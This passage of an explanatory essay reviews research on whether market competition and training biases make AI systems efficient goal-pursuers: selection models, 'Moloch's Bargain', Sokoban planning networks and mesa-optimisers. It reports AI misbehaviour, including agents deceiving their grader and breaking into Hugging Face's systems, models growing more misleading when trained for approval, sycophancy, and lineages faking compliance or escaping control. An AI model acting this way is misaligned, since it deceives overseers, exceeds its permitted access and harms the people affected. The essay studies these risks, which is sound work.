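Suppose helping humans uses up 10% of a copy's resources. If humans correctly judge whether a copy helped 90% of the time, a reward of 12.5% is enough. If they are right only 60% of the time, the reward has to be 50%. If they are guessing, no reward is large enough, because unhelpful copies receive it just as often. How much humanity gains from the help also makes no difference, since a richer humanity supports every lineage equally.

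The model has a further result for cases in which humans give no reward in normal times. Copies in a lineage share their parameters and infrastructure, so one failure can strike them all. If humans then restore mainly the copies that helped them, helping works as insurance. Let $p$ be the chance of such a failure in each cycle, and $h$ the lineage's ability to restore itself as a fraction of what humans can do for it. Selection favours lineages in which the share of copies that help is

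$$\frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-a)}{2a-1} - \frac{(1-p)\,h}{2a-1}$$

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With a failure in 5% of cycles, a cost of 10%, perfect recognition and no ability to self-restore, half the copies help. The share drops to 38% if humans are right 90% of the time, and to nothing if they are right less than about 74% of the time. It also drops to nothing, even with perfect recognition, once the lineage can do about 53% as much for itself as humans can.

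This gives Cowen part of what he wanted. Buyers can make helpfulness advantageous for AI systems, but only if they can tell real helpfulness from apparent helpfulness and the systems still need buyers. Lo and Zhao also find that harsher penalties don't fix poor recognition. If penalties are too strong, a lineage can gain more by faking compliance or escaping control than by complying. They present these results as conditions because nobody can yet estimate most of the quantities involved.

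How strongly competition pushes AI systems towards efficiency depends mainly on how well buyers recognise waste. A company can easily see that one coding agent took twice as long as another to fix the same bug. It will find it much harder to see that a strategic adviser missed a better plan, because it would have to think of that plan itself. Selection by buyers therefore pushes systems towards efficiency relative to those buyers, but pushes more weakly towards efficiency beyond what they can judge.

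### Systems that do not have to survive

Eric Drexler objects to the evolutionary comparison itself. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, he argues that biological selection acts on whole organisms that must stay alive to reproduce. All of an animal's abilities therefore exist because they served survival and reproduction or were by-products of traits that did. In machine learning, selection acts on parameters, architectures, data and training procedures according to how well they perform on tasks. An AI system can be copied from a file after years of disuse, so it doesn't need a drive to keep itself running.

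Drexler adds that improvements spread differently in AI development than in biological evolution. A dead organism contributes nothing further to its species, whereas gradient descent uses every poor intermediate version to find a better one. A bat can't inherit a bird's wing, but one AI company can adopt another's published idea within weeks. A product may also consist of dozens of models that run briefly for one task, in which case it is unclear what would be trying to survive.

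Drexler accepts that selection pressures on AI are real and compares them to the breeding of domestic animals. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors but depend on people for care. He expects AI systems to become very good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media already does, and considers this a serious danger. He also concedes that language models learn goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour from human writing, and that some designs could make this behaviour worse. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic, the opposite of selfish.

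Hendrycks, too, lists sycophancy as a way of appearing useful. He and his critics therefore agree about some of the behaviour that will spread, but disagree about whether it leads to systems that seek power for themselves.

Hendrycks argues from the premise that competition takes much of the choice out of human hands, which suggests a reply to the comparison with breeding. A farmer may love gentle cows, but if rivals sell cheaper milk, the farmer has to keep the cows that give the most. The farmer does lack freedom here, but this competition produced an animal that gives a great deal of milk and would do badly in the wild. Competition among breeders strengthens profitable traits, and a trait that helps the animal survive spreads only if it is also profitable.

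Competition among developers might favor some self-preserving traits. A company that sells AI systems gains when customers find its product difficult to remove, even though the customers lose. The seller benefits when the system persists, so Hendrycks's conclusion is more plausible here than in a market where buyers can easily switch. But this gives no reason to expect the system to be efficient, because a company whose customers can't leave has less need to make its product good.

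### Why buyers may pay for restraint

Some arguments about AI risk assume that competition favours unconstrained maximisers, agents that pursue an outcome in the world at large and accept no limits on how they bring it about. For this to be true, developers and buyers would have to want such agents, or the agents would have to outcompete others after release.

Buyers have good reasons to want limits on agents. Even an agent with the right goal may miscalculate, and a company that has given the agent access to its accounts and servers could lose both. Employers restrict human staff for the same reason. A new purchasing manager, however talented, usually can't sign a ten-million-dollar contract. Many jobs also don't require unlimited goals. An agent that cares only about the quality of the code it is writing can do that job as well as one with plans for the whole economy.

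Suppose an unconstrained purchasing agent earns a company \$120,000 a year and a restrained one earns \$100,000. In 1% of years, the unconstrained agent causes \$5 million in damage, an average of \$50,000 a year. If the company bears all of the damage, the restrained agent is worth \$30,000 a year more. If other people bear four-fifths of it, the company loses an average of only \$10,000 a year, and the unconstrained agent is worth \$10,000 a year more. The two agents are worth the same to the company when it bears 40% of the damage.

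Whether the market rewards restraint in AI systems depends largely on who bears the losses that unrestrained systems cause. Courts, insurers and customers who leave after a scandal all increase the company's share of those losses. A developer that expects to sell to the same customers for years also has a reason to protect its reputation. These incentives weaken if developers believe they are in a race that one of them will win for good, or if their tests fail to show that an unrestrained system is unsafe. Developers may also find it easier to reward good outcomes than rule-following. For example, a trading firm sees its profit every day but may wait years for a court to rule that a trade was illegal.

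Restraining an agent can reduce its performance very little. Chess programs consider only legal moves and never try to distract their opponents or tamper with the clock, yet they are far stronger than any human. Similarly, we could design a trading agent that chooses the same trade as a pure profit maximiser but makes it only if it is legal, so that it would give up only the profits from illegal trades.

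After release, an unconstrained agent has more options, but everyone it harms can respond. If its abilities are close to those of the people and systems around it, they can often detect what it does, sue its owner or cut off its access. These responses may fail if it is far more capable than they are. The claim that unconstrained agents win is therefore strongest for poorly supervised systems well beyond human ability. In today's markets, competition seems more likely to produce agents that pursue limited goals with little waste.

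### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to succeed in a market. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to be truthful.

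For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, commented on the messages and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to produce the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

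The table shows the results for the second version. A model with no improvement would win 50% of contests against its untrained self.

| Model and task | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
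| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

"Misleading" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two. For both models, El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts.

The models became better at persuasion. El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches, and the people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. Competition reduced waste slightly on the measure used in training.

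The evidence that competitive success caused the dishonesty is weaker. The paper's headline figures for sales, a 6.3% gain and a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, come from different training methods. The method that produced the larger gain in sales increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. With that method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its success in sales hardly changed. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

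Some of the errors also look more like carelessness than strategy. One trained model gave the number of deaths in a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78, a change unlikely to win anyone's attention. By contrast, another model described a watch case as silicone, which might well attract a customer, although the product description didn't mention the material.

El and Zou's experiment involved less competition than the paper's title suggests. Both messages came from the same model, and no rival adapted to what that model learned. They also did not train a comparison model for the same length of time on messages chosen at random, or by an audience that checked the facts, so the results do not show how much of the dishonesty came from the audience's preferences and how much from fine-tuning of any kind. The study shows that training for approval raises approval and often lowers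 accuracy, but it gives no evidence that the models acquired a new goal, such as deceiving people or gaining market share.

### Selection for the task and for good conduct

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied agents that sometimes have to choose between completing a task and following a rule. For example, an assistant might receive an urgent request for a confidential document. In their model, a lineage of copies faces one such choice per generation. The environment then rewards either completing the task or following the rule, and it rewards the same choice for every copy. Copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others disappear.

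If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage is the one in which 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose good conduct, for the same reason that selection favours a mixture of early- and late-hatching insects. A single copy would do best by always choosing the task, and so would the lineage if each copy independently faced its own customer.

Brennan and colleagues use the model to compare two environments. The first is a sandbox in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, which favours always choosing the task. The second is a simulated human environment with 144 kinds of situation, in 60 of which humans never reward the task. A lineage that always chooses the task dies out there the first time humans reward good conduct, after an average of 1.6 generations. A system that succeeds in the sandbox can therefore fail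 almost at once in the human environment, with no change in its abilities.

They also trained small neural networks in the simulated human environment for 20,000 generations. Some networks learned to predict which choice the environment would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to repeat choices that had earned a reward. Among the networks that could revisit all their past experience, the one trained to predict came very close to the best mixture. A lineage that followed it would still be about 90% as large as the best possible lineage after 100 generations, while one that followed the network trained with REINFORCE would fall to about a third of the best lineage's size in a single generation.

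The network trained with REINFORCE approached the choice that is best for an individual copy, so it was more efficient than the network that matched the mixture. The networks had the same information about the environment but different training objectives.

The researchers then tested the networks in situations where humans never reward the task, but where the task was worth up to twice the highest value in training. At the highest value tested, the REINFORCE network with full access to its experience chose the task 69% of the time, and the predicting network chose it 9% of the time. For values within the training range, both networks nearly always followed the rule.

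Each of these networks trained alone, and the competition between lineages exists only in the mathematics. The experiment therefore shows how the training objective affects behaviour under a particular kind of selection, but not whether competition between real language-model agents would have the same effect.

Brennan and colleagues connect their model to an incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had tested about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity, measuring success only by whether they captured a piece of data, known as a flag, from a target program. For 30 to 40% of the targets, the intended route to the flag was closed. About 700 of the agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and much of the agents' activity went into understanding or deceiving the program that graded them. We would expect this behaviour from agents shaped only by their score.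 But the researchers acknowledge that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired it. Some agents also showed restraint or helped others without benefiting themselves, which we would not expect from agents selected for selfishness.

### Whether selection has enough rounds

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because several generations could pass in a few minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime. Lo and Zhao use a more realistic figure for current systems, one cycle of training and deployment every three months to a year, or 25 to 120 cycles in a human generation.

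A variant with a 10% advantage needs 97 releases to go from 1% of the market to 99%, which would take about 24 years at four releases a year. With a 1% advantage it would need 231 years, but a variant that doubles its odds with every release needs only 14 releases, or three and a half years. Today's release cycles are fast enough to select for large differences that buyers notice, such as whether an agent can finish a job at all, but too slow to remove small inconsistencies or build up a faint tendency towards self-preservation.

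Lo and Zhao's simulations show the same thing. They started with populations of AI systems that human control had made helpful, then removed the control. In three examples, selection eventually favoured lineages in which between 20% and 48% of copies help. After 50 cycles, an average of at least 87% of copies still helped, and the populations typically needed 600 to 2,200 cycles (300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year) to come close to their final state.

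Customers can switch models between releases, so market shares can change within weeks. But they can choose only among the models that exist, and only a few companies make the most capable ones. With so few competitors, a famous brand or a cheap supply of chips can easily affect market share more than a modest difference in how well the models pursue goals.

Copying is also less exact between releases than within one. Every running copy of a model has the same parameters, so selection can act among copies of one release only if their instructions or tools differ. The next release, however, may start from new parameters and inherit only the data, architecture and training methods. If a model sold well because it rarely gave up on a difficult task, its successor will share that trait only if the same methods reliably produce it, or if the developer noticed it and trained for it.

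Developers usually study complaints, measure failures and change the training accordingly, which improves the next model without waiting for worse ones to disappear. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, compares learning and selection mathematically. If learning is fast enough relative to selection, lineages that pass on what they learn adapt faster than lineages that rely on selection alone, and lineages whose agents also search for improvements adapt fastest. For today's language models, then, competition probably matters most because it gives developers a reason to put effort into training.

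Conditions for selection are better among agents that share a model and differ only in their instructions, like those in the simulated market with inherited prompts. Anyone can copy a prompt exactly, change one line and compare the results the same afternoon, so a thousand rounds could take only weeks. But a prompt can only draw on abilities and tendencies that the model already has.

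## How training picks one policy among many

The training objective rules out policies that score badly, and inductive bias determines which of the remaining policies training selects. Gradient descent does both at the same time, but distinguishing them helps predict which traits a learner will have. If no policy can do a task well without a certain trait, every successful learner will have that trait, whether or not it faces competition. If any of several traits would work, different learners may end up with different ones.

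### Knowledge that long tasks require

The clearest result about what a task demands concerns world models. A world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must have learned one if it is good enough at a wide range of long tasks. The theorem makes these assumptions:

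- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The chances of each result depend only on the current state and action, and they never change.
- A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as "reach the loading bay, then the charging point", or a choice between several such sequences. The number $n$ is the goal's depth.
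- Somebody gives the agent a goal, and the agent acts on it. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance that any policy could have.

If the best possible policy reaches a goal 90% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.2, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. An agent with $\delta = 0$ is efficient at these goals relative to every observer.

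Now let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate $\hat P$, without looking inside the agent, whose error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table shows this limit for a result that happens half the time.

| Goal depth | Success relative to the best policy | Largest possible error |
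|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 51 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 501 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 100% | 0.01 |

An agent needs accurate knowledge of all but rare events to achieve long goals, even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. For a result with a probability of 0.001, even an optimal agent's error limit at depth 51 is 0.006, six times the probability itself. The agent can therefore be quite wrong about unlikely results and still meet the conditions.

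In the proof, the agent faces something like a series of bets. Suppose a door in the warehouse opens 70% of the time when our robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can push the door ten times and have it open at most $r$ times, or push it ten times and have it open more than $r$ times. The robot must commit to one option at the start, by taking one action for the first and a different action for the second.

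The probability that the door opens at most six times is 35%, and the probability that it opens at most seven times is 62%. An optimal robot therefore chooses "more than $r$" up to $r = 6$ and switches to "at most $r$" at $r = 7$. From the switch alone, we can work out that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the range narrows to 69.4% to 70.4%. The range is wider if the robot sometimes chooses badly.

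Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions and left no guarantee that the method would work. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

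### What the theorem leaves open

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal at every goal it can reach with its next action, we can't infer any limits on the probabilities of its actions' outcomes from its policy. If pulling a door opens it more often than pushing, the agent only has to know that pulling is better, not whether it works 60% or 90% of the time.

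The theorem also does not imply anything about what an agent will want. Each goal comes from outside the agent, and the proof assumes the agent is competent at pursuing it. An agent could satisfy every condition and still do nothing when nobody gives it a goal. The theorem does not show that the agent plans, either. In principle, a table listing the right action for every goal and situation would qualify, because we could extract the door's probability from its entries.

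The proof does not depend on how the agent learned. Equally competent robots must contain the same knowledge whether they trained alone, trained against a rival, or were programmed by hand. Finding a world model in an AI system is therefore not evidence for competition or for inductive bias. Richens and colleagues apply similar reasoning to animals. A solitary animal that has to get simple navigation tasks right the first time, because failure could kill it, would also need a world model. That model could support the advanced cognitive abilities whose evolution some theories attribute to social complexity.

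The proof requires only a small set of simple goals. The knowledge an agent needs for those goals would in principle be enough to work out a good policy for any other goal in the same environment, but the training objective does not determine whether the agent uses that knowledge for goals outside its training.

### The Bayesian approximation

To describe inductive bias mathematically, it helps to think about functions instead of parameters. A function $f$ is the complete rule that maps a network's inputs to its outputs, and many different settings of the parameters can produce the same one. Suppose we set all of a network's parameters at random. The probability that the network then computes $f$ is the prior probability $P(f)$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $f$ once we also require the network to fit the training data $S$:

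$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

The term $P(S \mid f)$ measures how well $f$ fits the data, and $P(S)$ is the same for every function. The probability of a function after training is therefore proportional to its prior probability, which represents the inductive bias, times its fit, which represents the objective. In the simplest version, the fit is 1 if the function gets every training example right and 0 if it doesn't. Training then only eliminates functions, and the remaining ones keep the same relative odds.

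Taken literally, the formula describes drawing random parameters until a network fits the data. Gradient descent instead starts from one random setting and improves it step by step, so it might favour functions that are easy to reach. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is noisy because it calculates each step from a random sample of the data. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives conditions under which this noise would make SGD sample parameters with the Bayesian probabilities. The noise would need to have the right strength and be the same everywhere and in every direction, which real training does not guarantee.

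Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training produced each function with an estimate of that function's Bayesian probability. They trained each network between 10,000 and a million times, from different random starting values, to sort examples such as images of handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and film reviews into two classes. Each run normally stopped as soon as the network got every training example right. The researchers then recorded how the network labelled a set of new examples, and treated each pattern of labels as a different function.

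Mingard and colleagues compared the probability that SGD trains a network to a particular function with the function's Bayesian probability, which is the chance that a network with random parameters computes that function, given that it fits the training data. The two correlated closely for several architectures and variants of SGD. Among functions that fit the training data perfectly, the Bayesian probability varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A tiny fraction of these functions had most of the probability, and training nearly always ended on one of them. The functions in this fraction were simple and made few errors on new data. The researchers concluded that the inductive bias comes mainly from the way a network's parameters translate into functions, and that SGD contributes less.

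This is good evidence for small classifiers, but much weaker evidence about modern AI agents. Nobody can train a frontier language model 10,000 times and count the results. The Bayesian probabilities were estimated with a method that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Mingard and colleagues mention earlier work that used a different method and found larger discrepancies. The formula also assumes a fixed set of training data. In reinforcement learning, the data depend on what the agent does, so an agent that never tries the east door gets no data about what is behind it.

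### What ten bits are worth

Random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. People often call this tendency an Occam's razor, after the principle of preferring simple explanations, as in the title of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). A common way to express it is as an upper limit on the prior:

$$P(f) \;\lesssim\; 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, the length in bits of its shortest description, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. If $a$ is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the limit.

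Suppose two policies earn the same reward in training. One takes 40 bits to describe and the other takes 50. If $a$ is 1 and both policies are as probable as the limit allows, the shorter one is favoured by

$$\frac{2^{-40}}{2^{-50}} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

to 1. If these are the only policies with that score, training will produce the shorter one 99.9% of the time.

This advantage disappears as soon as the two policies score differently on the objective. If a single exit in the east wall rules out "head north", the probability of that policy falls to zero in the simplest version of the formula, however short the policy's description is.

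The number of alternatives also affects which kind of policy training produces. A particular policy that takes ten more bits to describe is 1,024 times less likely than the shorter one, but ten more bits allow up to 1,024 times as many descriptions. If one general procedure and 1,024 different bundles of context-specific heuristics do equally well in training, and each bundle is ten bits longer, training is as likely to produce one of the bundles as the general procedure. With enough such bundles, the general procedure is an unlikely result even though it is more probable than any single bundle.

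The calculation is also sensitive to quantities that nobody knows for a real agent. If $a$ is 0.5, the odds are 32 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1. The formula gives only an upper limit on probability, so a policy with a short description may still be improbable. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. The theory ignores this because changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, but when two policies differ by only ten bits, the choice of language may determine which has the shorter description. Training depends on which policies the network can easily express, and these may not be the ones that are easy to describe in English or computer code.

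Simplicity in this sense has little to do with the size of the network, and a very large network can still compute a simple function. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports experiments in which the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

### Where the bias comes from

The architecture determines which functions random parameters tend to produce. Mingard and colleagues took a network that classified pictures of clothing and added max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest signal from each small region of an image. This raised the Bayesian probability of the most accurate function they had found, and training produced that function more often.

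Switching between common optimisers, which are versions of gradient descent, had a smaller effect, changing the frequencies slightly but measurably. Changing the number of examples in each training step also had an effect, but adjusting the step size could cancel it out.

The order of training has no effect in the Bayesian formula, because $P(f \mid S)$ depends only on the full set of data, but it could matter in real training. For example, our warehouse robot might spend a year in buildings with the exit in the north wall and then move to buildings with exits on every side. Gradient descent would then start from a policy that heads north, and adding exceptions may take fewer changes than replacing that policy with a search for the exit. A robot trained on all the buildings mixed together might learn to look for the exit from the start. If the two robots end up with different policies after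 training on the same buildings, the Bayesian approximation leaves out an effect of training order.

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from parameters already shaped by pretraining on human text, so the relevant description length is the number of bits a policy needs beyond what the model already contains. Suppose that for an untrained network, "look for the exit" takes ten bits more than a bundle of heuristics, because the network would have to learn what an exit is. If pretraining has already supplied that concept and this saves 20 bits, "look for the exit" becomes ten bits shorter than the heuristics. Its odds change from 1,024 to 1 against to 1,024 to 1 in favour.

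These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why results from untrained networks may not carry over to language models. Human writing describes people pursuing goals in many situations, and even Drexler accepts that models can learn goal-directed behaviour from it. The example also shows that the line between objective and bias depends on which stage of training we are explaining. The model learned what an exit is because this helped it predict text, so the concept came at least partly from the pretraining objective, but it acts as a bias in the later stage.

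### Networks that taught themselves to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The player has no opponent, so the game is a good test of whether a network can learn to plan without competition.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone. It usually has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. It has no built-in module for predicting the results of moves or searching through them, and its reward depends only on placing boxes and finishing levels quickly. Yet the DRC played as well as systems with planning modules, and it solved more levels when it was made to wait a few steps before its first move. This suggested that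 it was planning, although clever heuristics might have produced the same behaviour.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied such a network with linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, a probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. The probes did much better than similar ones that received only the board, which means that the network had already computed much of the answer.

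Together, the predictions formed a map of routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the network build these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. If the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the map predicted its later moves more accurately.

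They then altered the map to see if the agent's behaviour would change. In 200 levels designed for the test, the agent could take a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. The researchers changed the stored numbers so that the network represented the short route as one it would never use. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases. In levels where the choice was about a box's route, the figure was 80.6%. Random changes of similar size worked in only 28% and 4% of cases, so the network was using the map to decide what to do.

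In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in a DRC they trained themselves. Their probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also noticed that early in a level, the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, which looks wasteful because every step reduces its reward.

The circles give the network time to plan. Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and they improved faster during the circle than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks with a low-penalty "do nothing" move, the networks used it in place of many of the circles. If the agent skipped a circle to save a few steps, it would act on an unfinished plan and might push a box into a corner,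 where it would be stuck permanently. We therefore have to count the time an agent needs to think before we call it inefficient.

### How the learned planner works

A later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plans to individual parts of the network. A DRC stores its memory in channels, each of which is a grid of numbers with one number for each square. Some channels stand for a direction, so a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan in four steps:

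1. It marks the first few squares of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
2. A small set of weights extends each route by one square in its current direction. Other, weaker weights let the route turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

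The weights in the second step encode how a push changes a box's position, as part of a world model that nobody built into the network. To test whether the channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what 59 of them had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, had the same main components, so the result was not specific to one training run.

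The researchers go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term for an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Whether it is one depends on the definition. The 2024 study looked for a search process that generates several complete or partial plans, predicts the value of each and picks the best. It tentatively concluded that the network has no such process. The 2025 study found that the network does choose between competing routes, but by the cruder method of taking the one with the strongest signal.

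The objective and the inductive bias explain different features of that method. The reward penalises every step, so the objective favours short routes. But the numbers in the direction channels don't measure route length. The network usually picks the shorter route because it takes less time to build and so connects box and target first. By interfering with this process, the researchers could make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The objective explains why the network usually takes short routes. But a network that compared lengths directly could have scored just as well, so only inductive bias can explain why this one relies on which route connects first.

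It is harder to say which of the two explains the planning itself. Both groups trained their networks on about 900,000 levels and tested them on new ones, so memorising solutions would not have worked. A policy without foresight would often have got stuck, so the task itself may require something like planning. The world-model theorem doesn't settle this, because it applies to agents that can pursue many goals on request, and a Sokoban network has only one. But these results show that a network can learn to plan without a rival.

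### How much the architecture mattered

A DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it applies the same weights to every square. A rule such as "extend the route by one square" therefore applies everywhere automatically, while a rule for one particular corner must also include a way to recognise that corner. In terms of the simplicity bound, the architecture shortens the description of the general rule. The 2025 study used this to get a network trained only on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level, by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

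The architecture also affected the form of the plans. Bush and colleagues found little sign that their network stored a list of its next ten actions. It planned with a map instead, which suits its board-shaped memory. When they trained a DRC on a simplified version of Pac-Man, they found little evidence of the concept they had used to read the agent's route in Sokoban, although their probes could read a modified version of it.

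Other designs also learned to plan, but not equally well. A DRC with one layer that runs once per move formed plans that were reliable only for the near future. Both groups also tested a ResNet, which has no memory from one move to the next, so it built its plan from scratch at every move and refined it from layer to layer. Planning therefore doesn't require memory between moves. But the ResNets, like the DRCs, apply the same weights across the whole board, and none of these experiments shows whether a network without that feature would learn to plan.

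The 2024 study reports enough figures to compare its ResNet and its DRC at the same level of success. The ResNet had more than twice as many parameters.

| Network | Training steps | Levels solved, same type as in training | Harder levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% |
| DRC | 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| DRC | 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The first two networks solved the same share of new levels of the type they had trained on, with almost equal average rewards of 10.29 for the ResNet and 10.21 for the DRC. On harder levels, the DRC did seven points better. Since the two networks did almost equally well on the training objective, the gap on harder levels probably comes from inductive bias. The comparison covers only one network of each kind, and the solve rates on the training type come from just 1,000 levels, so the true rates could differ by about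 a point. But the ResNet had the slightly higher reward, so if the training objective favored either network, it favored the one that did worse on harder levels.

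## Whether inductive biases favour general goal pursuit

The Sokoban networks learned to plan, but each pursued one goal in one game. To come close to instrumental efficiency across many domains, an AI system would need a more general way of pursuing goals. When training rewards narrow and general policies equally, only inductive bias can favour the general ones.

People often confuse whether training gives a system a general procedure for bringing about outcomes with which outcomes the system pursues. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and an AI whose goal is to follow its instructions can be equally efficient, so an argument about which goals AI systems will have may not show how well they will pursue them.

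### One procedure in place of many rules

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may produce networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, a term Taufeeque and colleagues later applied to their Sokoban planner.

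One of their reasons is compression. Suppose our warehouse robot needs 30 bits to store the right route for each floor plan, and 3,000 bits to store a procedure that finds a route through any of them. With fewer than 100 floor plans, the stored routes are shorter. With 1,000, they take 30,000 bits and the procedure still takes 3,000, so a learning algorithm biased towards short descriptions will favour the procedure. The procedure also needs a model of what the robot's actions do. But as Richens and colleagues proved, a robot good enough at many long tasks must have such a model anyway, so only the search adds to the description.

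Training on a new floor plan every time would favour the procedure even without an inductive bias towards it, just as exits in every wall would rule out "head north".

Training also reinforces general tendencies more often than specific rules. Suppose the robot trains equally often in 100 kinds of warehouse. A rule for one kind affects what the robot does in 1% of runs, so reward can strengthen it only in those. Reward can strengthen a tendency to look for the exit in every run. When a new kind of warehouse is added, no rule covers it, but each success there strengthens the general tendency further. Similarly, each pretraining text teaches a language model a little about that text and about patterns that many texts share, and the shared patterns come up far more often.

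A learner might compress its values as well as its methods. Suppose developers reward an assistant for correcting errors in code, checking its sources and admitting when it is unsure. It might come to treat all three as cases of one value, accuracy. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, calls this value systematization. He has also argued that a very intelligent system might take this so far that its goal becomes extremely simple and has little to do with what people wanted.

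The first half of Ngo's argument bears on efficiency, because an agent with fewer separate values has fewer ways to work against itself. The second half concerns only what the goal is. Values also may not compress as readily as beliefs do. A simple theory of physics makes better predictions because the world has regularities, but simple values don't predict anything, so their simplicity helps only if it saves the system some capacity or effort.

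### Where narrow rules do better

Applying a stored rule is faster than searching for a plan. The Sokoban agents walked in circles to give themselves time to finish planning, even though every step was penalised. Rules can also be more reliable. If a plan depends on 20 independent predictions and each has a 99% chance of being right, the whole plan has only an 82% chance of being right. A rule that has worked thousands of times in the same situation doesn't depend on such a chain of predictions.

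These advantages matter most where training is narrow. If a developer scores a model on only a few kinds of test, the model could earn full reward by learning a separate habit for each.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in an essay for the blog AI Optimists, add an objection from the researcher Beren Millidge. A system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another, and it has to give up shortcuts that work only for the current one. Training a whole network for a particular task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so they do not expect the goal to sit in a separate slot where training could swap it for another. This is a good objection to complete flexibility, but it is weaker for a commercial assistant. Customers bring the assistant thousands of different tasks, so most of the information that is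 useless for one task helps it earn reward on another sooner or later.

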